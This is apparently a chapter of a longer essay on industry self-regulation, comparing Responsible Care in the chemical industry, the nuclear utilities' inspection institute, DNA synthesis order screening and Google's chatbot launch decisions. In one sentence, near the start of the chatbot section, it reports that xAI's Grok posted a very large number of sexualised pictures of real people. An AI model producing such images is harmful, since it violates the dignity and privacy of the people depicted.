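Customers rarely punish a company for harming strangers, but its competitors have a reason to restrain it, because they may suffer if the harm damages the whole industry's reputation. American chemical companies tried to police themselves after Bhopal, as nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island, and the utilities seem to have done it much better.

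### One company's accident and its rivals' reputations

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies had no part in the accident, but the public judged the industry as a whole. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

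In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) used share prices to measure what this shared reputation cost. They tracked the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. (Andrew King, who worked on both studies, is not the Brayden King who studied boycotts.)

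An average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% before Bhopal and by about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a rival's accident lowered a chemical company's share price roughly as much as its own accident normally would.

Companies that share a reputation have a common interest in safety, but each also has an incentive to leave the expense to the others. For example, a hypothetical chemical company could spend $10 million a year on safer equipment, which would prevent an expected $4 million in losses to the company and $16 million in reputational damage to its competitors. The industry would gain $10 million overall, but the company would lose $6 million, so it does not buy the equipment. It still benefits if its competitors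 buy theirs. A code of conduct prevents this free-riding only if breaking the code costs the company more than the $6 million it saves.

A few companies may act without being forced. King and Lenox suggest that a company as large as Du Pont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it gains from improving it, even if smaller companies contribute nothing. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which followed chemical companies for ten years, found evidence that they took part in a self-regulation programme to sustain it for the whole industry's benefit, rather than for benefits reserved for members. This helps explain why companies join, but does not show whether they keep their promises.

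### What Responsible Care required

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, employees' health, transport, customers' handling of products, and relations with people living near the plants.

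The codes listed what companies had to organise but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had expelled none. It offered help to companies that were falling behind and relied on embarrassment at industry meetings to get the rest to improve. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far companies in the same industry may punish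 one another for breaking a joint agreement.

A code without penalties appeals most to dirty companies. They pay the same fees and do the same paperwork as clean ones, but they gain more from membership because they are more likely to face a lawsuit, an inspection or a campaign, and can then point to it as evidence of good intentions. If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the code, those that do get little credit and have less reason to continue. Membership can distinguish careful companies only if joining is too burdensome for careless ones, which requires somebody to check compliance.

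King and Lenox found that in 1990 members released more toxic chemicals than other companies with plants of similar size in the same branch of the industry. This is weak evidence that Responsible Care attracted poor performers, because the association had existed since 1872 and imposed the programme on companies that already belonged to it. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join over the next six years or that clean ones left.

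### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed its members' behaviour using the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals every year. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

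A pound of arsenic is much more dangerous than a pound of alcohol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry

Members improved more slowly than non-members, where improvement means that the relative emissions of a company's plants fell from one year to the next. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for all lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only modest evidence that it made pollution worse.

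Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years. The industry improved faster after 1990, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme. This may be because the programme made outsiders pay more attention to the companies that had not joined.

Any such comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If companies that find it unusually hard to cut pollution join for help or protection, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on membership that should not directly affect a particular plant's pollution. For instance, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead a company to join,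 which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

The size of that increase is uncertain. The method assumes that companies do not apply what they learn about cutting pollution at one plant to their others, which is odd because the programme was meant to spread good practice. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant and was compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Neither version found an average reduction. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013)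 describe a wider dispute among economists, some of whom consider voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others useless or harmful.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that membership improved safety. This may be because companies have more to lose from an accident than from routine pollution. Barnett and King estimated that an accident that injured three or four employees cost the company about 1.4% of its market value, and that a death cost a further 2.6%.

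### How the industry repaired its name

After 1989, the average chemical accident no longer had a noticeable effect on other companies' share prices. Barnett and King checked whether investors were forgetting Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change. The effect shrank because accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. Non-members gained as much as members, so companies could benefit from the better reputation without joining.

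Barnett and King think openness was the reason. The association's members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials about the risks and helped one another respond to emergencies, while the association itself spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured a local Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears and that the company's honesty mattered to him.

Some of that reassurance was probably justified, if members were having fewer accidents. But members' reputations recovered even though membership did not detectably reduce their pollution. Unlike fishermen who share a lake, who have to protect the fish, companies that share a reputation can sometimes protect it by changing what people think, which is often cheaper than changing what the companies do.

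### Outside certification

The association eventually stopped relying on members' own reports. When Lenox presented the pollution findings again in 2002, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 the association required independent certification of every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that said his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the self-regulation programme.

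The pollution studies cannot show whether certification worked, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes that resemble the earlier version. Certification should at least make it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But an auditor who checks a management system can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if the waste is not falling. How much certification helps depends on what the auditor measures and what happens to a company that fails.

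### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and also to follow stricter government rules. Two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that every American nuclear utility belongs to.

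The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a book about the institute and its effects. The title comes from a remark by the institute's founding chairman, who said that after the accident "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", meaning that an accident at any plant could affect all the others.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only.

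The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and then two weeks on site. It examined maintenance, engineering and training, watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed the reactor starting up or shutting down. Writing the report took another week, and discussing it with INPO's president could take one more. The plant had to respond with a list of corrections, and INPO followed up on plants that were doing badly. INPO also posted useful lessons on a private website for the other utilities, without naming the plant.

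INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and most of the others received a 2. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A grade of 5 led to a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a presentation by a former head of INPO. Jack Devanney, a blogger and critic of the federal regulator, says a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without belonging to INPO. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the plants effectively insure one another, so a careless operator threatens the others' money as well as their reputations.

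INPO keeps its reports from the public, which probably makes plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes. But it meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC one of its assessments. Each time, the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

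### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. According to Ellis, the share of its maximum output that a typical plant could supply rose from 63% to 92%. The median stayed close to 91% from 2007 to 2014. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably safer, but reliability is not the same as safety. Owners also had a commercial reason to make this improvement, because a reactor earns more when it runs for more hours.

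The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence that INPO made reactors safer than it seems. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of 40 years without one would be about 45%. If INPO made every reactor ten times safer, that chance would rise to 92%. An improvement that large would make the clean record about twice as likely, but the same record could easily have occurred without INPO.

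Researchers also cannot compare nuclear plants inside INPO with plants outside it, because every nuclear utility joined at about the same time, whereas some chemical companies stayed outside Responsible Care. The NRC was changing then too, which makes INPO's effect harder to isolate. Rees could use his interviews to explain how inspections and peer pressure changed managers' habits, but not to measure how many accidents they prevented. His book appeared in 1994, so it does not cover the decades since. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, treat INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons why the nuclear industry has managed its risks relatively well.

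INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes Three Mile Island as only the first of several events that forced plants to reconsider their approach to safety. Although the size of the improvement is unknown, INPO probably made reactors safer, because it found specific faults, made plants correct them and helped to shut down at least one bad operator.

### Why the nuclear scheme was stronger

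The two schemes differed in almost every respect that might matter, at least before the chemical industry's reforms.

| | Responsible Care until 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | All 26 nuclear utilities |
| Who assessed a company | The company itself | About 20 inspectors, many from other utilities |
| Who learned the result | The trade association | All the chief executives, and the regulator if the problem was serious |
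| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Shutdown |

Two cases are too few to calculate how much each difference contributed. Comparing them with other industries that share only some of these features helps narrow the answer.

A small membership makes it easier to notice a bad performer and embarrass its chief executive, but companies still have an incentive to free-ride. In the invented example, the company loses $6 million by buying safer equipment, whether 26 competitors or 150 share the benefit. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme, also with few members, that let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after several banks had badly underestimated the danger of falling house prices.

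Competition was also weaker in nuclear power. Utilities mostly served their own regions, and no foreign rival could ship in cheaper electricity from a less carefully run reactor. Chemical companies faced competitors at home and abroad that had made no promises. This may explain why their association asked so little of its members, but not why those members did no better than American non-members, which competed in the same markets.

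Coal ash is a better test of whether weak competition is enough to make companies careful. When political opposition blocked government rules for storing this toxic waste from power stations, electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Protection from foreign rivals clearly did not make the utilities careful enough, though one accident does not prove that the plan had no effect.

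Mutual inspection was probably more important. A chemical company could write a flattering report on itself, but a nuclear plant had to satisfy inspectors who ran similar plants and knew where to look for problems. Other industries may find mutual inspection hard to copy. Ellis notes that American reactors use essentially identical technology and that utilities have no trade secrets to protect from one another. A chemical manufacturer might reasonably refuse to let a rival's engineers study its process for two weeks, and joint bodies of AI companies face the same difficulty.

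Insurers help restrain companies only if they can tell careful ones from careless ones. After Bhopal, some became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. This hurt the whole industry and gave no company a reason to improve. In nuclear power, grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) let insurers charge badly run plants more.

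The NRC's power to close a plant made the other pressures more credible. Managers who ignored their peers could expect INPO to tell the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Companies that behave well also need some assurance that others cannot cheat. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, observes that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on somebody forcing the free-riding minority to comply.

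But a powerful regulator was not enough by itself. The NRC existed before Three Mile Island, when safety practices were "appalling", according to the publisher's description of Rees's book. INPO added inspectors with recent experience of running reactors, whom the government might have found hard to recruit at public salaries. The chemical industry had regulators too, but Responsible Care gave them no independent assessments to act on.

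INPO's greater success therefore most likely came from combining expert inspection with a state that can use the results. King and Lenox similarly concluded that "informed outsiders" are needed. The oil spill commission thought Responsible Care had succeeded, mainly because of peer pressure, but the pollution data do not show that success. The commission did agree that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

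### Learning from somebody else's disaster

Both schemes began only after a disaster. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public or government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Ellis also lists a single shared crisis among the conditions that made INPO possible.

Even then, nearly five years passed between Bhopal and the American version of Responsible Care, and more than twenty before every member needed outside certification. The nuclear utilities founded their institute within a year of Three Mile Island, and they were lucky that the partial meltdown killed nobody. If the first serious failure of a technology left no survivors, or a society too damaged to recover, its makers would have no chance to introduce such reforms afterwards.

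Companies could learn from other industries and found a safety body before a disaster, but the oil companies did not. By the time of the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been inspecting reactors for years. After the spill, American companies and the government made tankers safer but did little to prepare for an accident in deep-water drilling. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon accident killed 11 workers, experts were still urging the oil industry to create a body like INPO.

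## DNA synthesis companies and the screening of orders

Unlike the oil companies, DNA synthesis companies agreed on common safety rules before a disaster forced them to. In 2009 five of the largest adopted a protocol for checking orders, although no law required one. The agreement has lasted 17 years and gained members, even though reputation should be a weak restraint here. The companies' customers are scientists, and the checks mainly protect people who have never heard of the companies.

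A laboratory that needs a particular gene can order it online. The customer sends the sequence of chemical units in the DNA, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Scientists use such DNA to develop drugs, vaccines and crops, but a few sequences belong to dangerous viruses or carry the instructions for a toxin. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how the risk became widely known in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus without starting from a live virus. A company can refuse to fill a dangerous order, though ordering DNA is only the first step in a complicated process.

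To screen an order, a company first compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, its staff look into who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. Many matches are false alarms, and vaccine researchers may have good reasons to order pathogen sequences, so somebody with scientific training often has to decide.

### How the companies agreed on a protocol

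Blue Heron Biotechnology, an American company, was one of the first to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Other companies began to worry in 2004, when Congress made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. The wording was so broad that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and the companies feared they might help someone commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

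In June 2006, a reporter for The Guardian had a short fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London. The story brought DNA synthesis companies bad publicity, and Epstein and colleagues think the companies probably took it as a warning that one misused order could damage the whole industry. That summer, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to harmonise their security practices. The group worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

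By 2009 companies were arguing about how much screening they could afford. An association of five German companies drafted a code under which experts would examine the closest match to each order. Two larger manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a fully automatic check, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already did better, and the two manufacturers withdrew the proposal within about two months.

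On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol covers how members check sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report orders, and comply with regulations. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* adds that members promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories doing legitimate research.

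The founders presented this as a safety measure and a way of working with governments. GeneArt's chief executive, Ralf Wagner, hoped the Consortium would promote "internationally consistent approaches to safety and security", according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. In the version of the announcement on ATUM's website, a lawyer for Integrated DNA Technologies said the companies had consulted the FBI and other departments for more than three years. The short-lived group of 2006 had been more open about its motives; its founders wanted to lobby for sensible regulation and have it in place before anything went wrong.

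The five founders claimed 80% of the market, but reports of the launch differed on which market this was. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) called it the synthetic DNA market, while the trade magazine GEN wrote that the companies produced 80% of all synthesised genes. GEN's description is more plausible, because genes were then a small part of the trade in custom DNA.

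The Consortium has since grown to 36 members, which again make up about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can become voting members, and smaller ones can join without a vote. The German association's members stayed outside at first because they had their own code. Many other providers have never joined, though anyone can follow the protocol.

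Outside checks have found that companies screen unevenly. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without publicizing it. Zakaria and colleagues also point out that many providers in poorer countries are not necessarily opposed to screening, but have no policy to follow because their governments have not yet taken up the subject.

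The Consortium's 36 members make up about 5% of those providers. Their market share is a good measure of how much legitimate trade the protocol covers, but not of safety, because a single failure anywhere could cause a catastrophe.

### Why screening does not pay by itself

A hypothetical company earns $10 million a year without screening and is worth $200 million. Screening would cost it $1 million a year in staff and software, plus $2 million a year in lost profit from customers who went to a faster or cheaper rival. The gain from not screening, G in the condition q × L > G, is therefore $3 million a year.

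Suppose a DNA synthesis company is worth $200 million and saves $3 million a year by not screening orders. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an unscreened order leads to a catastrophe that screening would have prevented and that investigators trace to the company. Even if this destroyed the company, its expected loss would be $20,000 a year. The chance would have to exceed 1.5% a year for the company's expected loss to outweigh its savings. But if the catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm at 1 in 10,000 would be $100 million a year, more than 30 times what the company saves.

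Cheaper DNA has also made the saving from not screening more important. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that the labour of assessing flagged orders makes up a growing share of the cost. If checking an order costs $20, for example, that is 2% of a $1,000 order but 20% of a $100 order.

Customers have little reason to prefer a company that screens orders. Scientists notice when screening delays their own orders, but they cannot see whether the company screens other people's, and the DNA they receive is equally useful either way. A careless sale also gets no press coverage unless a reporter placed the order or somebody misuses the DNA.

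Some professional buyers care whether companies screen orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* mentions researchers who have committed to buying only from companies that do. Blue Heron, now part of Eurofins Genomics, advertises on its *Sequence Screening* page that it is a "proud member" of the Consortium. But the company also attests on that page that it meets federal requirements, so the advertising may be aimed less at customers' consciences than at their need to satisfy the government that funds them.

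### What keeps companies screening

If customers put so little pressure on these companies, the leading ones probably screen partly because of professional norms. Many people in the industry are scientists who sell to other scientists, and Blue Heron was screening years before the Guardian's story. The quick defeat of the cheaper method in 2009 also suggests that companies cared what their peers thought, because no shopper had heard of the dispute. This kind of reputation restrains only companies that want the respect of that small community.

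The prospect of regulation also mattered. American officials had been working on screening guidance since 2007, and the Department of Health and Human Services published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) eight days after the Consortium's launch. The founders almost certainly knew it was coming, because they had been in talks with the government for years. They could hope to influence the official protocol by showing that a common one could work.

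Export law gives companies a more direct reason to know what they are selling. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says companies have long had to screen orders to comply with export controls in more than 50 countries, and that these laws are still the main means of enforcement in most places. The industry's screening is therefore not entirely voluntary. But export law punishes a company only after regulators find that it has shipped dangerous material abroad without a licence, which is much narrower than a duty to screen every order.

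Finally, the companies share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, so a careless company can free-ride on the others' caution. The Consortium has limited means of preventing this, even among its members. Before joining, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but nobody has to test it again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). This is more than the chemical industry originally asked of its members, but much less than the regular inspections that nuclear utilities accept.

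It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most, because each would lead companies to screen orders. Norms best explain why some companies screened first, and the prospect of regulation best explains why rivals agreed on a common protocol in 2009. Fear of losing customers explains very little. The companies also gave up relatively little by screening, since they refuse only a few orders.

### From guidance to conditions on research money

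In December 2006 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended mandatory screening standards and wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because it was easier to update and did not require a new regulator. They issued it in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), anyone who received federal research funds would have to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screened orders. The government was using buying power to set terms for suppliers, as restaurant chains did when they refused modified potatoes. But the providers vouched for their own compliance, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticised this for leaving "dangerous gaps".

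The first requirements were due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days later President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), he asked for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Officials missed the deadline by 15 months, during which buyers and suppliers did not know which rules would apply.

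The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it a considerable improvement. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.) Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory.

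The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will write the standards and test both suppliers and their screening systems, so companies' own assurances will no longer be enough. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended tying research funding to screening.

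The policy would give the invented company a financial reason to screen if federally funded laboratories provided $4 million of its $10 million profit. Without screening, it would lose those customers and earn $6 million. If it screened every customer, it would earn $7 million. But a company with no federally funded customers would still earn $10 million without screening and $7 million with it. NTI adds that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen the private ones but does not have to.

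Private research is a substantial gap in screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Trump's order had aimed to extend screening to such research, but the new policy only encourages this. A later president could also change the policy, and the agency's testing depends on funding.

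The funder Sentinel Bio nevertheless welcomed the policy as a big step. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), its staff members Joshua, Janika and Tessa say they want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This is much more ambitious than the Consortium's 80%, which is a share of sales rather than of companies. They also warn that advances in biotechnology and AI could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, so even full participation would not guarantee effective screening.

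Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks providers to screen orders and researchers to buy from providers that do, but it is not legally binding. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would make screening compulsory in the European Union, but the European Parliament and the member governments must first agree on a text. New Zealand has its own initiative.

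American rules may affect foreign companies sooner than their own countries' laws do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions for selling in the United States could spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Importers' objections to modified wheat similarly affected producers in other countries. But a foreign supplier that sells only in its home market would not face this pressure.

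### Why careful companies ask for binding rules

Several DNA companies want the law to go further than the new policy. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He writes that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a provider that skips it may win the order. He wants national standards, oversight and penalties for companies that ignore them.

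In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter's warning that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market.

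A company that has already decided to screen has a commercial reason to ask for a law requiring all companies to do so. A hypothetical company earns $7 million if it screens and its rivals do not. If the law made everyone screen, the company would regain the $2 million it had been losing to those rivals and earn $9 million. It would still pay $1 million for screening, as would its competitors. For a company that does not screen and has no federally funded customers, the law would reduce profit from $10 million to $9 million, so that company has a financial reason to oppose it.

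The leading companies can be sincere in asking for a screening law even if they would benefit from it. It would be cheapest for them to stop screening, but they have not. Their support for a law is also better evidence of their sincerity than a pledge, because the law would expose them to penalties if they later became careless.

Still, established companies could gain from rules that are too burdensome for newcomers. A screening department that costs $1 million a year would take 2% of sales at a company with sales of $50 million, but half at one with sales of $2 million. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the risks of legislation. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues instead that uniform standards support innovation and help prevent capture. Which is right will depend on how much the standards cost a small company.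 Free screening software would lower that cost. Tessa Alexanian, who now leads Sentinel Bio's work on DNA security, spent several years building an open-source screening tool.

Congress has two bipartisan bills before it. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026 by Tom Cotton, a Republican, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California is considering similar requirements, but Gammack would prefer a national law because differing state rules would be hard to administer. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

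## Chatbots and image generators at Google and xAI

Unlike the DNA synthesis companies, Google is one of the best-known companies in the world, and in 2022 it was keeping a capable chatbot from the public, partly to protect its reputation. Google dropped this restraint soon after a smaller company released ChatGPT. xAI showed much less restraint in January 2026, when its chatbot Grok posted a very large number of sexualised pictures of real people on a social network.

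### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. It became famous in June 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. Google fired him the next month, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. The public still could not use LaMDA outside a limited trial.

OpenAI, then a start-up backed by Microsoft, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within days. At a Google staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. According to Newsio (2022), chief executive Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would harm Google more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Entrepreneur reported that Dean said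 Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk".

The risk was real because chatbots of this kind often state false things fluently, and billions of people relied on Google's search engine for facts. Google had already used language models in its products, but mostly where users did not read the models' output.

The articles about the meeting all repeat one report by the broadcaster CNBC, so they amount to a single source. Executives facing worried staff also had an obvious reason to describe being late as being careful. Google had commercial reasons to wait as well, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements, and each answer cost more to compute than an ordinary search. Reputation was probably an important reason for the delay, but it is hard to say whether Google would have waited for that reason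 alone.

Google never promised to keep such models private. Dean told the same meeting that the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". According to *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022), James Manyika, another senior executive, was still stressing the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" later that month.

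### How a start-up's success made caution expensive

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion and a start-up worth $20 billion have equally good chatbots. Each expects to gain $1 billion from a launch, with a 10% chance of an embarrassing failure that would cost it 3% of its value. The large company's expected loss is 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion, so it waits. The start-up's expected loss is 10% of $600 million, or $60 million, so it launches.

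The start-up's chatbot succeeds, and the large company's managers now think that waiting any longer would add a 10% chance of losing business worth $50 billion. Launching would avoid that expected loss of $5 billion, so the gain from launching (G in the condition q × L > G) rises from $1 billion to $6 billion. This is twice the expected cost of embarrassment, so the company launches too, although its chatbot is no more reliable than before.

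Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. An advertisement for Bard included its false answer that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so years earlier. When the press reported the error on 8 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

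That was far more than the average fall of 0.46% in King's study of boycotts, but it doesn't prove that Dean was right about the risk. Investors were probably worried mainly that Google was losing to Microsoft, which had presented a search engine that used ChatGPT's technology the day before. Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, but its shares had no comparable fall. If so, investors punished Google for seeming to be behind, which gave it a reason to move faster.

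Some Google employees complained that the company was falling behind, whereas at German drug companies in the 1980s, internal doubts had slowed biotechnology down. Two of LaMDA's main developers had left in 2021 to found a chatbot start-up, Character.AI. In early March 2023, workers questioned Pichai again after a demonstration of Bard that Mollman (2023) calls "demoralizing".

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain later that month, with much the same defect that Dean had given as a reason for caution. In April Pichai acknowledged in a television interview that nobody in the field had solved the problem of false answers (Murray, 2023). By then Google had added a button that let users check Bard's answers with an ordinary search. Pichai could now say that all such models gave false answers, an excuse that would have been much weaker if Google had launched first.

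Google held back for about 21 months between announcing LaMDA and announcing Bard. It might have held back much longer if every other company able to build a chatbot had stood to lose as much.

### The suspension of Gemini's images of people

Google still worried about its reputation despite competition. In February 2024 it added a new image generator to Bard, which it was renaming Gemini. Users soon found that requests for German soldiers of 1943 could produce pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had adjusted the generator to depict a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. On 22 February, within days of the pictures spreading online, Google suspended the generation of all images of people. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 4% the following Monday.

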